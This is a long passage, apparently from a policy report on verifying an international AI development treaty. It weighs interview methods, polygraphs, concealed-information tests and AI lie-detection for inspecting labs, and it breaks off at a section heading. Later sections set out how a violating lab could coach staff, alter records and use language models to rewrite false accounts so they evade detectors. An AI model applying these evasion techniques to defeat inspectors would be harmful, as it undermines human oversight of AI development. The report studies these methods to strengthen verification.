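An honest engineer may give a vague answer because a fuller one would seem boastful, presumptuous or disloyal. If she repaired the storage fault that stopped the March job, for example, she might say that the team dealt with it. Castillo cites research by Lee and colleagues (1997) in which Canadian and Chinese children read stories where a teacher asks a child about a good or bad deed. The Chinese children rated telling the truth about a good deed less favourably than the Canadians did, and rated lying about it more favourably. Children's views of stories in the 1990s are weak evidence of how adults at an AI lab would answer an inspector today, but they illustrate how a person could play down her own part without hiding anything forbidden.

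Hierarchy could affect how staff answer questions about decisions. If an inspector asks why the team lost its chips for a week, an engineer may feel that only her manager should answer. "You would have to ask him" sounds evasive, and in the research on complications, such reasons for not answering count as a sign of lying. An American engineer who has just spoken to the company's lawyers might give the same answer.

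Loyalty matters most when inspectors ask for names. Methods that count checkable details favor people who say who was with them, but an engineer may not want to give a foreign official a colleague's name. The second experiment by Tache and colleagues offers some support for this. Participants who scored higher on a scale of loyalty to a close, hierarchical group mentioned fewer people in their timelines, about 0.9 fewer for each extra point. Inspectors could first ask for ticket numbers and times, which are just as easy to check and don't single anyone out, and then find the names in the records.

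An inspector should not assume that a Chinese engineer holds these values. A young researcher who did her doctorate in Toronto, for example, may be blunter than the inspector. In the same experiment, the published individualism score for a participant's country of birth barely correlated with the participant's own answers about values (correlations between −0.19 and −0.05).

If an official from the engineer's own government sits in on the interview, the interviewer cannot tell whether her short answers come from deference, fear or both.

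### Choosing who asks the questions

Inspectors who speak the engineer's language well are probably the best choice, though the evidence is indirect. In several studies, judges were more accurate and less suspicious when assessing native speakers. Dando and colleagues found clear differences in detail when interviewer and interviewee shared a background, but they did not test mismatched pairs, so their results can't show that matching helped. Their plausibility ratings show that the bias can return when someone at headquarters reads the translation. A Mandarin-speaking interviewer's report should therefore go to a reviewer who can read the Mandarin transcript.

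School Mandarin would not be enough for an inspector. *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, a thesis on the 284 judges in the later study, found that less fluent judges were more likely to believe the speakers. A half-fluent inspector might also be too trusting, perhaps because they would miss what was odd about an answer.

China would probably accept a Mandarin-speaking Singaporean more readily than a Mandarin-speaking American. Few people speak Mandarin natively, understand training clusters and have interviewing experience, so most teams would need two or three people to cover all three skills.

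Engineers who speak good English could answer in English. The Indian students in the study by Dando and colleagues gave about as many details in English as in Hindi, but they were studying in Britain and used English daily. The listener would still need to guard against finding engineers implausible when they speak a second language. The engineer should choose the language at the start, because an inspector who insisted on English would make honest people look worse.

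Interpreters let almost any inspector question almost anyone, but they shorten answers and can introduce contradictions. Mandarin verbs have no past tense, so if an engineer says that the team used a block for tests in March and the interpreter leaves out "in March", the inspector may hear a claim about today that the records contradict. An engineer who understands some English also hears each question twice, and the extra time to think makes unexpected questions less effective. Inspectors should employ the interpreter themselves, agree on technical vocabulary beforehand and ask for full translation instead of summaries. A second interpreter should check the recording of any passage that seems to contradict the evidence. These precautions are common sense, and the experiments did not test them.

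A mixed team might pair a technical inspector with a Mandarin-speaking interviewer, who could explain that "you would have to ask my manager" is an ordinary reply at that lab. The closest evidence is a 2012 study by Castillo and Mallard, in which judges learned how people from the other culture normally behave. This reduced their bias but did not make them more accurate. A native speaker on the team might therefore save honest engineers from suspicion without catching more liars, which would still be worth the extra salary. None of the experiments tested a mixed team.

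The best-supported precaution is to compare an engineer only with colleagues who do the same job, speak the same language and have the same kind of interviewer. Comparing people in the same job would also allow for confidentiality. Dando and colleagues conclude that the best cut-off between liars and honest people may differ by culture, and the restaurant study suggests that cultural differences can be larger than the differences the inspector is looking for.

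Using a cut-off set in another country could cause interviewers to disbelieve many more honest staff. By the rough estimate for criteria-based scoring, interviewers would disbelieve about 59% of honest engineers bound by confidentiality. If Chinese engineers' accounts were also half a standard deviation less detailed for cultural reasons, which is an assumption, the same cut-off would lead interviewers to disbelieve 77% of the honest ones. A cut-off based on colleagues' answers would reduce this to about 39%. That is still far too high to justify accusing anyone, but the Chinese lab would no longer look worse than the American one just because its staff said less.

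Two people are too few for the comparison, but ten cluster engineers interviewed in Mandarin by the same team would give a rough idea of what is normal. The comparison also fails if most of the group knows about the violation, or if the lab has told everyone to keep answers short, because a liar would then look like everybody else.

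## Polygraphs, memory tests and automated lie detection

No machine measures lying directly, so none can spare inspectors from judging accents, manners and thin accounts. The polygraph beats chance when the question concerns one specific event, but it almost certainly does worse with the general questions that inspectors at an AI lab would mostly have to ask. A related test, which checks whether someone recognises a secret detail, has a sounder basis and produces fewer false alarms. But inspectors can use it only if they already know such a detail or can test a small group in which several people know it.

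### How a polygraph examination works

The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweating. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific committee, describes the usual procedure. For the cluster engineer, it might go like this:

1. The examiner goes through the questions with her, so that both understand them in the same way. He also tries to convince her that the machine will catch any lie, for example by asking her to lie about something trivial and showing her the reaction. These demonstrations sometimes involve a trick.
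2. The examiner chooses comparison questions that make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever broken a rule at work?"
3. She puts on the sensors and answers yes or no to a mixture of comparison questions and relevant ones, such as "Have you worked on a training run that the lab didn't declare?"
4. The examiner compares her reactions. If she reacts more strongly to the relevant questions, he concludes that she may be lying. If she reacts more strongly to the comparison questions, he usually concludes that she is truthful.
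5. If a relevant question produced a strong reaction, he asks her why. She may explain a misunderstanding, or confess.

This comparison question test rests on the theory that liars worry most about the relevant questions and honest people worry most about the comparison questions. But an honest engineer might worry most about the relevant questions if she thinks the foreign inspector has already decided she is guilty. The Council cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars are supposed to if others suspect them or if they belong to a stigmatised group, and both could be true of a Chinese engineer facing American examiners.

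In CREST's recorded debate *The Polygraph*, the psychologist Aldert Vrij says that examiners who believe someone is guilty put more stress on the relevant questions, which makes that person more likely to fail. He adds that the British Psychological Society opposed the test because examiners have to mislead people about why they ask the comparison questions. A treaty that adopted the test would have to let inspectors deceive the other side's citizens, and that would be hard to negotiate.

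### How accurate the polygraph is

The Council measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven studies of real investigations. Among studies in which examiners disbelieved about 10% of honest people, the share of liars they caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

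An index of 0.86 does not mean that examiners are right 86% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as for checklist scoring, and with A as the index, the best cut-off gives:

**share correct = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) ÷ √2)**

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.86) is 1.08, the point with 86% of the bell curve below it. The share correct is then about 78%. Don Grubin, the forensic psychiatrist who defended the polygraph in the CREST debate, said the Council had reported 80–90% accuracy for single-issue tests, which is probably this misreading.

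Even the 78% figure probably overstates how accurate polygraphs would be in verifying a treaty. Nearly all the studies concerned one specific incident, usually a mock crime, and the Council believes they overstate accuracy in real investigations. It considers screening less accurate still, because the examiner doesn't know what the person may have done and has to ask something like "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person?" Asking AI lab staff "Have you done any prohibited research since the agreement?" would be worse, because an engineer who is unsure what counts as prohibited could be uneasy about an honest answer or calm about a false one.

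For these reasons, the Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for US agencies to rely on in screening their staff. It also noted that a screen for a handful of spies would flag far more loyal employees than spies. It advised agencies that used the polygraph anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and it worried that officials might relax other precautions when people passed.

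Inspectors who had already found a mismatch could ask a much more specific question, such as "Did you start the job that ran on 9 March?" If the 78% accuracy figure holds for both lies and truths, a failed test would raise the chance that a randomly chosen engineer at the invented lab was lying from 2% to about 7%. An inspector's unaided impression that she was lying would raise it to about 2.4%. The polygraph would therefore add some information, but an engineer who failed it would still very probably be honest.

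Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) defend the test in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. They combined 138 datasets, and in 11 studies close to the median, examiners' verdicts were right 86% of the time. That figure leaves out inconclusive results, which made up 18% of tests on innocent people and 10% on guilty people. Honts and colleagues also found that the test worked better in real cases than in the laboratory, and they take this as evidence that critics are wrong to dismiss the laboratory studies.

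Studies of real cases can make the test look better than it is, however. Suppose a guilty suspect fails the test. The examiner presses him, he confesses, and the confession confirms that the test was right. If he passes, nobody presses him, he doesn't confess, and the mistake may never enter the data. The studies then contain many of the test's successes and few of its failures. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, conclude that the Council's verdict still holds. They argue in part that a test no better than chance could, under certain conditions, look highly accurate. Honts and colleagues object that the critics are treating a thought experiment as evidence. But the critics don't need to show that this happened in every study to cast doubt on the field results. Their argument applies much less to the laboratory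 studies, where researchers know who lied, and those studies still show the test doing well above chance.

Fear of the polygraph may also make it useful. Grubin describes a British comparison in which sex offenders who took polygraph tests made about five times as many new disclosures relevant to managing them as offenders who did not. Vrij accepts that offenders disclose more, but points out that the polygraph is always the last examination, and that any method used last will tend to bring out something new. He also says that the tests have had no effect on reoffending. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a working polygraph than to an inert machine they believe to be one. AI researchers can read the Council's report, so inspectors should not rely on them believing that the polygraph works.

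### Recognising a code name

The concealed information test checks whether a person recognises a particular detail. Suppose a whistleblower has told inspectors that a lab's hidden run has the code name Lantern. The examiner attaches sensors to the engineer's fingers to measure sweat and asks whether the project was called Harbour, Quartz, Lantern, Sparrow or Willow, pausing after each name. She answers no every time. The five names should mean equally little to her if she has never heard of the project, but if she worked on it, she will probably sweat slightly more when she hears Lantern, as people tend to when something significant catches their attention.

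The Concealed Information Test does not require the interviewee to be afraid or even to be lying. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, considers it the only physiological method with a proper scientific basis. Vrij, who harshly criticizes other polygraph tests, calls this one brilliant.

The examiner can set the chance of a false alarm in advance. With five equally plausible names, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the true one. The examiner therefore asks several questions about different details, such as the month the run began or the building that housed it. If there are five questions with five options each, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to exactly k of the true answers is:

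**C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5 − k)**

C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of five. Adding up the results gives the false alarm rate for any pass mark. The last column of the table assumes that an employee who knows the details reacts most strongly to the true answer 70% of the time.

| True answers needed to fail the test | Innocent people who fail | Knowing employees who fail (assumed) |
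|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 17% |

Measured results are fairly close to the first row. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites an analysis of earlier experiments with an average hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 4%. Ben-Shakhar knew of only two studies of real criminal cases, both from the Israeli police. False alarms were as rare as in the laboratory, at 2% and 5%, but the examiners missed 42% of the guilty in one study and 20% in the other. They had asked each suspect only two or so questions, right after an ordinary polygraph test, when reactions may already have faded.

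If inspectors matched the better of the two police results, an 80% hit rate with 5% false alarms, a failed test would raise the chance that a randomly chosen engineer knew of the run from 2% to about 25%. That is much stronger evidence than a failed comparison question test, but she would still probably not have known of the run.

Some published accuracy figures leave out awkward cases. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, the concealed information test correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent ones. But the examiner had set aside five of the 39 examinations, mostly because people seemed to be breathing deeply or moving their fingers to disturb the readings. Three of those five people were guilty. Counting those three as misses would lower the share of guilty people detected from 88% to 75%. Attempts to beat the test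 are likely to be more skilful at a lab whose government wants the project to stay hidden.

### Details that only insiders know

Finding good questions would probably be harder than running the test. Each question has to be about a detail that the inspectors know, that the guilty person noticed and remembers, and that innocent staff do not know. Ben-Shakhar cites an estimate that the FBI could have used the test in only about 13% of its polygraph cases. The Japanese police run about 5,000 tests a year, usually with five questions each, which shows that the method is practical for a trained force. However, Honts and colleagues point out that this covers only about 0.6% of Japanese criminal investigations.

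Forgetting is a limited problem for these tests. In experiments that delayed the test by one or two weeks, people forgot side details, such as a picture on the wall, but still reacted to central ones, such as the weapon. An engineer who spent three months on Lantern is unlikely to forget the name, although she might well forget which meeting room the team used.

Leaks are more serious. An honest engineer could have seen "Lantern" on a shared calendar or heard it at lunch without knowing what it was. When researchers tested people straight after a mock crime, they could not tell the guilty from innocent people who knew the crucial details. They could do so after a delay, because the innocent had forgotten more. Inspectors could reduce the problem by showing the engineer the list beforehand and asking which items, if any, she recognises and why. Ben-Shakhar reports that previewing the questions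 did not make the test less valid.

Inspectors must also choose the false names carefully. If Sparrow was the name of a permitted project that the engineer worked on last year, she will react to it. If inspectors avoid every name the lab has used, Lantern may be the only one that sounds like the lab's usual choices. They should first try the list on people outside the lab to check that nobody picks out the true name.

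Inspectors who know the code name must already have a source. They can use the test to help work out who else was involved, but not to discover the project, and the lab will learn from it that somebody has revealed the name. If only eight people knew the name, the source is in danger. Inspectors could use the test more safely with details from documents or their own sensors, or after the source has left the country.

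### Finding a detail by testing a group

Examiners can also use the test to search for a detail they don't know, as long as the options they present include the true answer. They look for the option that produces the strongest reaction. One person's reactions are noisy, so researchers have tried averaging reactions across a group.

*Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach* (Meijer, Bente et al., 2013) reports a test of 20 groups of five students. Each group planned a mock terrorist attack by choosing one of five countries, then one of five cities in it, then one of five streets. The members then sat separated by screens while an examiner who did not know their choice presented the countries and measured everyone's skin conductance at once. If the average reaction to one country passed a set threshold, the examiner moved on to its cities, and then in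 the same way to the streets of one city. If nothing passed the threshold after three rounds, the test stopped.

The test found the right country for 19 groups, the right city for 13 of those, and the right street for seven of those 13. It gave a wrong final location for four groups and no answer for nine. Meijer and colleagues also simulated 10,000 groups with no secret to reveal. The method still picked out an option on a single question about 21% of the time, so by chance it would do so on all three questions only about 1% of the time. Inspectors could take seriously a location identified through three questions, but should give little weight to a single answer.

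All five students in each group knew the secret, which would seldom be true at a lab. Breska, Ben-Shakhar and Gronau (2012), in *Algorithms for detecting concealed knowledge among groups*, reanalysed data from three earlier experiments to see what happens when some of those tested know nothing. One of their methods averages everyone's reactions to find the likely true answers, then scores how strongly each person reacted to them to pick out who knows the secret. In most cases it worked nearly as well as the standard test, as long as at least two of the people tested, and preferably five or more, knew the secret.

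Breska, Zaidenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Psychophysiological detection of concealed information shared by groups*, then tried this with 115 people in 22 groups, each of which had planned either a kidnapping or a bank robbery. When the groups were large, the methods were as good as the standard test at separating people who knew the details from people who didn't. They were less accurate with small groups, but still better than chance.

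A rough calculation shows how much people who know nothing would dilute the result. Let *d* be the gap between an informed person's average reaction to the true answer and an uninformed person's, in standard deviations. If k of the n people tested know the answer, averaging shrinks the gap to *d* × k ÷ n, but it also shrinks the noise to about 1 ÷ √n. The strength of the group's signal is therefore:

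**signal ≈ *d* × k ÷ √n**

Meijer and colleagues measured a *d* of 1.12 for individuals on the country question, which gives 2.5 for a fully informed group of five. They measured 2.7. For the cities and streets the formula gives about 1.2 and they measured about 1.7, so it may be somewhat pessimistic. With a *d* of 1.12, the invented lab would look like this:

| People tested | How many know | Signal |
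|---|---|---|
| 8 who ran the suspicious block | 5 | 2.0 |
| All 1,000 technical staff | 20 | 0.7 |
| 50 chosen at random | 1 | 0.2 |

Pooling would therefore help inspectors most with a small team that they already suspect. Testing the whole lab gives a much weaker signal because the 980 other people add only noise.

Inspectors might use such a team to search for a second data centre. *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) replaced the list of places with a dot that moved across a map. The breathing and skin conductance of people who knew the location of a planned attack changed as the dot passed it, while those of uninformed people did not. An engineer might also react to her home town, so inspectors would need to compare several people or ask about places that matter to her.

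The same technique could extract trade secrets. An examiner could read out five possible sizes for the lab's next model, or five methods for training it, and learn which one the team had chosen even if the employee said nothing. To enforce an agreed narrow scope of questions, the lab would have to approve every option on every list, which would show it what the inspectors were looking for.

### Software that scores charts and reads transcripts

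Software has scored polygraph charts for decades. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* describes two established programs, PolyScore from Johns Hopkins University and CPS from the University of Utah. They filter out body movements and statistically compare reactions to relevant and comparison questions, which should reduce errors caused by an examiner's tiredness or prejudice. The Council expected modest gains at best from such programs, and in 2003 it found no proof of any.

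The programs still need correct examples to learn from. According to *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, banks use polygraphs to vet applicants and regularly retest staff in sensitive jobs, asking about matters such as bribery and leaks. Banks seldom find out for certain who lied. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* argues against treating a senior examiner's opinion as the truth, because a reviewer's disagreement with the first examiner shows only that two people hold different opinions. A program trained on inspectors' verdicts about AI engineers would learn to imitate the inspectors, including any tendency to disbelieve people speaking a second language.

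Language models don't need sensors, because they can judge from an interview transcript whether the speaker is lying. Brennen and Magnussen think if anything ever rivals the strategic use of evidence, it will probably be a highly efficient automated system. A model could apply the same standard to 50 transcripts in a few minutes, and it might detect patterns in wording that researchers have never thought to count.

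Whether inspectors could use such a verdict would depend on the model's accuracy on unfamiliar material. Models learn to detect lies from statements known to be true or false, and most of these come from experiments about trips, opinions and mock crimes. A model that learned from them that liars give fewer details might do well on new stories about trips but flag honest engineers who say little because they promised to keep their work secret. In the studies of detail, cut-offs from one experiment failed to carry over to another, even though those experiments were more like each other than like an interview at an AI lab.

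Before relying on a lie-detection model, inspectors could measure how well it works in a new setting. At a lab willing to help, volunteers could hide a real but harmless project while their colleagues told the truth, and the model could judge the transcripts without further training. The lab, jobs and language should all be new to the model, because a high score on held-back statements from the experiment it was trained on would be weak evidence of how it would perform at a lab in Beijing, for example.

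Comparing accounts is probably a better use of these models than scoring how likely someone is to be lying, since it does not require them to recognize lies and it gives the inspector specific conflicts to check. If three engineers say that the block was idle in the second week of March and a fourth mentions waiting in a queue for it, a model can flag the four passages and a person can check the schedule. The same model could compare each answer with the lab's records, on a computer that both sides control, and show the inspector only the passages that conflict.

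### Whether to build a better lie detector

Baker and colleagues accept that much more reliable lie detection could make interviews relatively robust, but they still think it is too open to abuse to recommend. Scher would sponsor the research and use the results as an extra layer of screening for high-risk researchers and for officials likely to know of covert projects. He thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation, but he ranks lie detection seventh of his eight mechanisms against covert projects, ahead of only sting operations.

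Scher's most ambitious argument is that better lie detection would build trust between states by making interviews, meetings and public statements more credible. If a minister could say "we have no secret training project" and prove that the statement was sincere, inspections could be less intrusive. Such a test might have helped Iraq in 2003, when few people believed its largely true denials that it had weapons of mass destruction.

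But a sincere statement can still be false if the speaker doesn't know the facts. A government that wanted to cheat could send a minister it had kept ignorant to take the test. Sincerity now also doesn't show that the state will comply next year, when the minister may have changed policy or lost the job. The test would be most useful for officials who could not plausibly be unaware of a project, such as whoever approves its electricity and budget, but a state with something to hide would be reluctant to offer them for testing.

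A reliable lie detector could also help a government hide violations. The government could ask every engineer, "Have you spoken to the inspectors?", and could vet the members of a secret project for loyalty far better than it can now. Whistleblowers, whom Scher ranks first among his mechanisms, would be among the first people caught. The technology might therefore strengthen interviews while destroying a better source of information. Scher also warns that bad actors could use verification measures for political repression, so he and Baker's team disagree less about the risk than about whether to accept it.

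Scher has a better case on weak signals, because acting on them does not require a new invention. The Council explained that doctors can use an imprecise screening test when a more accurate test can follow it, and that security agencies have no such follow-up for the polygraph. Treaty inspectors would sometimes have one, because they could compare an engineer's answers with job records and power readings. Each false alarm would then lead only to some hours of checking, provided that the lab never learned who had failed and nobody was punished for failing. Where no records exist, as with small forbidden experiments, a failed test would leave an engineer under suspicion with no way to clear herself.

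Governments could reasonably fund field trials of the concealed information test but not of the general lie detector. The concealed information test reveals only whether someone recognises an item on a list, which limits the harm it can do. But a government looking for a whistleblower could put an inspector's name on the list.

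## How a violator could prepare its staff

A lab hiding a training run would almost certainly coach the people who knew about it, and coaching would probably help more of them get away with lying, though nobody knows how many more. Mac Giolla and Luke list countermeasures among the practical issues that researchers have neglected, and only a few small experiments have used interviewees who knew the interviewer's method. In many other experiments the liars had only minutes to invent a story, so the published hit rates probably overstate how often interviewers would catch liars at a lab that had months to prepare. Some countermeasures would also make honest staff look worse and raise the false alarm rate.

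### Rehearsed and coordinated stories

Rehearsal mainly lowers the hit rate, the chance that a knowing employee gives something away. Vernham and colleagues report that preparation makes lone liars harder to tell from honest people, because their accounts become more plausible and consistent. As of their 2016 review, nobody had tested how planning affects the detection of lies told by a group. If rehearsal halved the hit rate from 20% to 10%, the chance that 200 interviews at the invented lab produce a lead would fall from 56% to 33%.

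A lab could also choose project members who lie well. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* suggests that methods based on the content of a statement may work less well on such people, who report mixing their lies with true material. The evidence is people's opinions of their own lying, which can be wrong.

Colleagues who agree on a story can be as consistent with each other as honest people are. In the studies that Vernham and colleagues review, people who judged groups of adults by their consistency were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time. Very close agreement might be a warning sign. If honest engineers each remember a given detail correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, five of them would all get one question right about a third of the time, but they would all get ten questions right only about once in 70,000 attempts. Five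 people with a good script could match that easily, but so could five honest people who had reread the same ticket that morning. The inspector should therefore ask each engineer what they read and whom they spoke to beforehand.

Inspectors could also interview two colleagues together after seeing them separately. Vernham and colleagues report that honest pairs correct each other, add to each other's accounts and finish each other's sentences more than lying pairs do. They think groups typically don't prepare for joint interviews. In a joint interview, though, one person's mistake can distort the other's memory, and a manager might silence a junior colleague.

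### Interviewees who know the method

Labs can read the same psychology papers as inspectors. According to *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, people have devised countermeasures to one new lie-detection method after another, and will probably respond to questions that make lying mentally harder by rehearsing. Brennen and Magnussen think reasonably sophisticated suspects could probably learn the criteria that some interview methods rely on.

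The few direct tests are more reassuring. In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), volunteers committed a simulated offence or a similar but innocent act, and some learned beforehand how the interviewer was likely to use evidence. The guilty volunteers who knew this planned differently and tried to be more forthcoming, but the change was fairly small and they remained less forthcoming than the innocent ones. The finding concerns their strategies, so it does not show how many more of them could have fooled an interviewer.

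In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies* (2020), Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues briefed half of 120 volunteer informants on how to avoid telling an interviewer anything new. Some interviewers asked direct questions, and others used the Scharff technique, which works by changing what the informant thinks the interviewer already knows. Briefed informants were supposed to stick to facts the interviewer already seemed to know, but the briefing did not help. They revealed 1.62 such facts on average, compared with 1.65 for the others. Both interview styles seemed similarly robust at gathering new information. Rantamäki and colleagues want future studies to train informants more thoroughly, and a lab could train its staff that way.

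*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* reports that counting checkable details works better when interviewers explain the method first. A liar who knows that someone will check the details still can't safely make them up, unless the lab controls the records.

Inspectors could test how well their methods withstand coaching before relying on them. Organisers of the mock projects that would test lie-detection software could coach half of the volunteers for several weeks, then compare the software's hit rates for coached and uncoached volunteers.

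### Accounts written by AI

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), a language model rewrote invented stories to look true. The study used 505 written stories about personal events, 262 of them invented. Readers who judged the original stories by their level of detail could tell true from false slightly better than chance (*d* = 0.30). When the invented stories were rewritten to fool people, readers did no better than chance (*d* = −0.04). Rewrites aimed at a simple computer classifier cut its accuracy from 64% to 51%, about chance.

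Rewriting a story to fool either human readers or the classifier had little effect on the other. Readers still did better than chance on stories rewritten to fool the classifier (*d* = 0.36), and the classifier was still right 63% of the time on stories rewritten to fool people.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a newer experiment. It compared human rewriters with Llama 3.3, an open model released in 2024. The model got 91% of the lies past a stronger classifier, compared with 53% for the humans, although the classifier had caught all of these lies with high confidence before they were rewritten. However, the rewriters could see the classifier's verdict after each of up to ten attempts, and a lab could get that feedback only if it had a copy of the inspectors'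 software.

Inspectors should therefore keep their software and scoring rules away from the lab, but each side of a treaty will want to know how the other judges its citizens. Baker and colleagues describe the same dilemma for technical checks, where openness lets both sides test a mechanism but may also help a violator fool it. They suggest making some details public and keeping others confidential. An interview programme could publish the subjects of its questions and the safeguards for staff, but not the scoring cut-offs.

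Inspectors should also give little weight to how honest a written statement sounds. Honest engineers use language models too, especially when writing in a second language, so polished wording is not a sign of guilt. Both experiments used written stories, and the storytellers did not have to answer questions about them. An engineer who has memorised an AI-written account of March would still have to answer a follow-up question about the failed storage server, and the account would have to match the power readings.

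### Training for physiological tests

Training staff to beat a polygraph test lowers the share of liars it catches, and should have little effect on the results of honest, untrained staff. The National Research Council warned in 2003 that countermeasures could make the polygraph less accurate, particularly for people with strong incentives and ample resources. In a 1994 experiment by Honts, Raskin and Kircher, about half of the guilty volunteers beat a comparison question test after roughly 30 minutes of instruction.

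Suppose training halved the hit rate from 78% to 39% and the false alarm rate stayed at 22%. A randomly chosen engineer at the invented lab has a 2% chance of lying, and a failed test would raise that chance to about 3.5%, compared with about 7% without the training.

An inspector can't treat apparent attempts to disturb the readings, such as deep breathing or fidgeting, as evidence of guilt, because honest people can seem to do the same. In the eye-tracking study, two of the five people whose results the examiner set aside were innocent.

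### Threats and claims of secrecy

Intimidation deters people from talking and makes honest people nervous and terse, so interviews detect fewer violations and produce more false alarms. Researchers can't ethically threaten volunteers' families to measure the effect, so the nearest evidence is from Iraq, where few scientists would speak privately to inspectors without a tape recorder.

The neutral venues that Scher and Thiergart propose would help during the interview, but staff could still face retaliation afterwards. *Article X*, a draft treaty clause published by If Anyone Builds It, would require states to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, including dismissal, blacklisting, harassment and threats. It covers employees, contractors and suppliers. But a state that ordered the violation would also be the one enforcing the ban on retaliation. Inspectors could meet a random sample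 of earlier interviewees again six months later, including people who had left the lab, and ask what had happened to them since. This would at least show whether anyone in the sample had disappeared.

A lab could instead tell its staff to treat almost everything as confidential. Inspectors would then learn almost nothing from scoring how detailed the answers are, but they might learn something from which questions staff refuse to answer. Suppose that 40% of cheating labs would discuss chip schedules for February and April but call the March schedule confidential, and that 5% of honest labs would do the same to protect a confidential product. The likelihood ratio would be 8, which would raise a 10% chance of cheating to 47%. A careful violator would refuse to discuss any month, but the other state could then complain that the lab was obstructing inspections.

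Baker and colleagues' private check of declarations avoids most of this problem, because an employee who only has to say whether the lab's declarations are accurate can hardly refuse on grounds of secrecy.

### Removed and altered records

Altering records could do more damage than coaching, because inspectors' best method is to compare answers with evidence. Suppose the lab edits the scheduler's history so that March shows only short chatbot tests. Employees who know about the violation study the edited version and give answers that match it. An honest engineer who remembers losing access to the chips for two weeks contradicts it and appears to be lying. If 30% of honest engineers and 10% of coached liars contradicted the false record, a contradiction would make an engineer less likely to be lying. Inspectors who see several apparently honest people contradict the same record should compare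 it with readings from a meter they control.

Keeping no records would probably slow a violator's research too. Scher points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. He suggests requiring labs to keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs. A large gap in these records would then be a breach, even if no one lied about it.

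He also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code. In such a system, software turns each day's files into a short digital fingerprint, which the lab signs and gives to the inspectors. The ledger would expose later edits, because the files would no longer match the fingerprint, but not a file that was false from the start.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the labs with read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and data on computing use. A violator would then have to fake ordinary work every day, which is much harder than preparing for a visit. Labs would object that this access exposes nearly all their trade secrets, and inspectors would not see a project on another network.

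### What preparation costs the violator

The people who write the cover story, run the practice interviews and edit the records may learn of the violation. Suppose that preparing the invented lab's 20 knowing employees means five more people find out. Twenty-five people who each have a 16% chance of slipping are about as likely to produce a lead as 20 who each have a 20% chance, so coaching helps the lab only if it cuts each person's chance of a slip from 20% to below 16%. It probably would, so the risk of slips alone is unlikely to deter a lab from coaching.

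Whistleblowing is a bigger worry for the lab, because coaching doesn't make people loyal. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting the violation in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 33% with 20 people and 40% with 25. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. If researchers knew about these operations, a real covert project might find it harder to recruit.

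Preparing staff also leaves traces, such as calendar entries and written scripts. A briefing alone is weak evidence of a violation, because honest labs would also brief staff to protect their trade secrets. A script that gave false dates for a job would be strong evidence, and anyone who received a copy could pass it on.

### Inspectors' replies and the tests of them

Researchers have tested some of the replies available to an inspector, but seldom on people who expected them.

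| Reply | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unexpected questions | Tested on pairs who had prepared together, with 60–80% accuracy in one study |
| Holding evidence back | Tested many times, and at least once on suspects who knew the tactic |
| Asking for checkable details | Tested; seems to work better when interviewees know about it |
| Unannounced second interview | Tested on 48 students, half of whom had prepared an alibi |
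| Interviewing colleagues together | Tested mainly on pairs |
| Short notice | Not tested on groups |
| Former staff and suppliers | No experiments; suppliers helped UN inspectors in Iraq |

Short notice would stop a lab from tailoring its story to a particular visit, but not from rehearsing a general one months ahead. It would help most against last-minute editing of records. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

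Unexpected questions lose their value once staff have told each other what they were asked, so inspectors would need a large stock of them and should use different ones on each visit.

Former staff and suppliers are harder for a lab to coach. Someone who resigned before the lab invented its cover story has never heard it, and a cooling contractor has its own invoices. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring data centre suppliers' public statements and asking them for documents. A state could still pressure a domestic supplier, so foreign suppliers may be more useful.

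Holding evidence back has the strongest support, and it can also make a coached employee abandon her script. The University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information* describes Lina Nyström's doctoral research on the Shift-of-Strategy approach. The interviewer presents evidence to persuade suspects that saying little is making them look guilty, and they then tend to say more. The approach is for people who agree to talk, so it would not help with an engineer who refused every question. Once inspectors reveal evidence, the lab will coach the next interviewee to explain it, so they should finish a round of interviews before showing any and save at least one reading for the next visit.

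## Error rates of a whole interview programme

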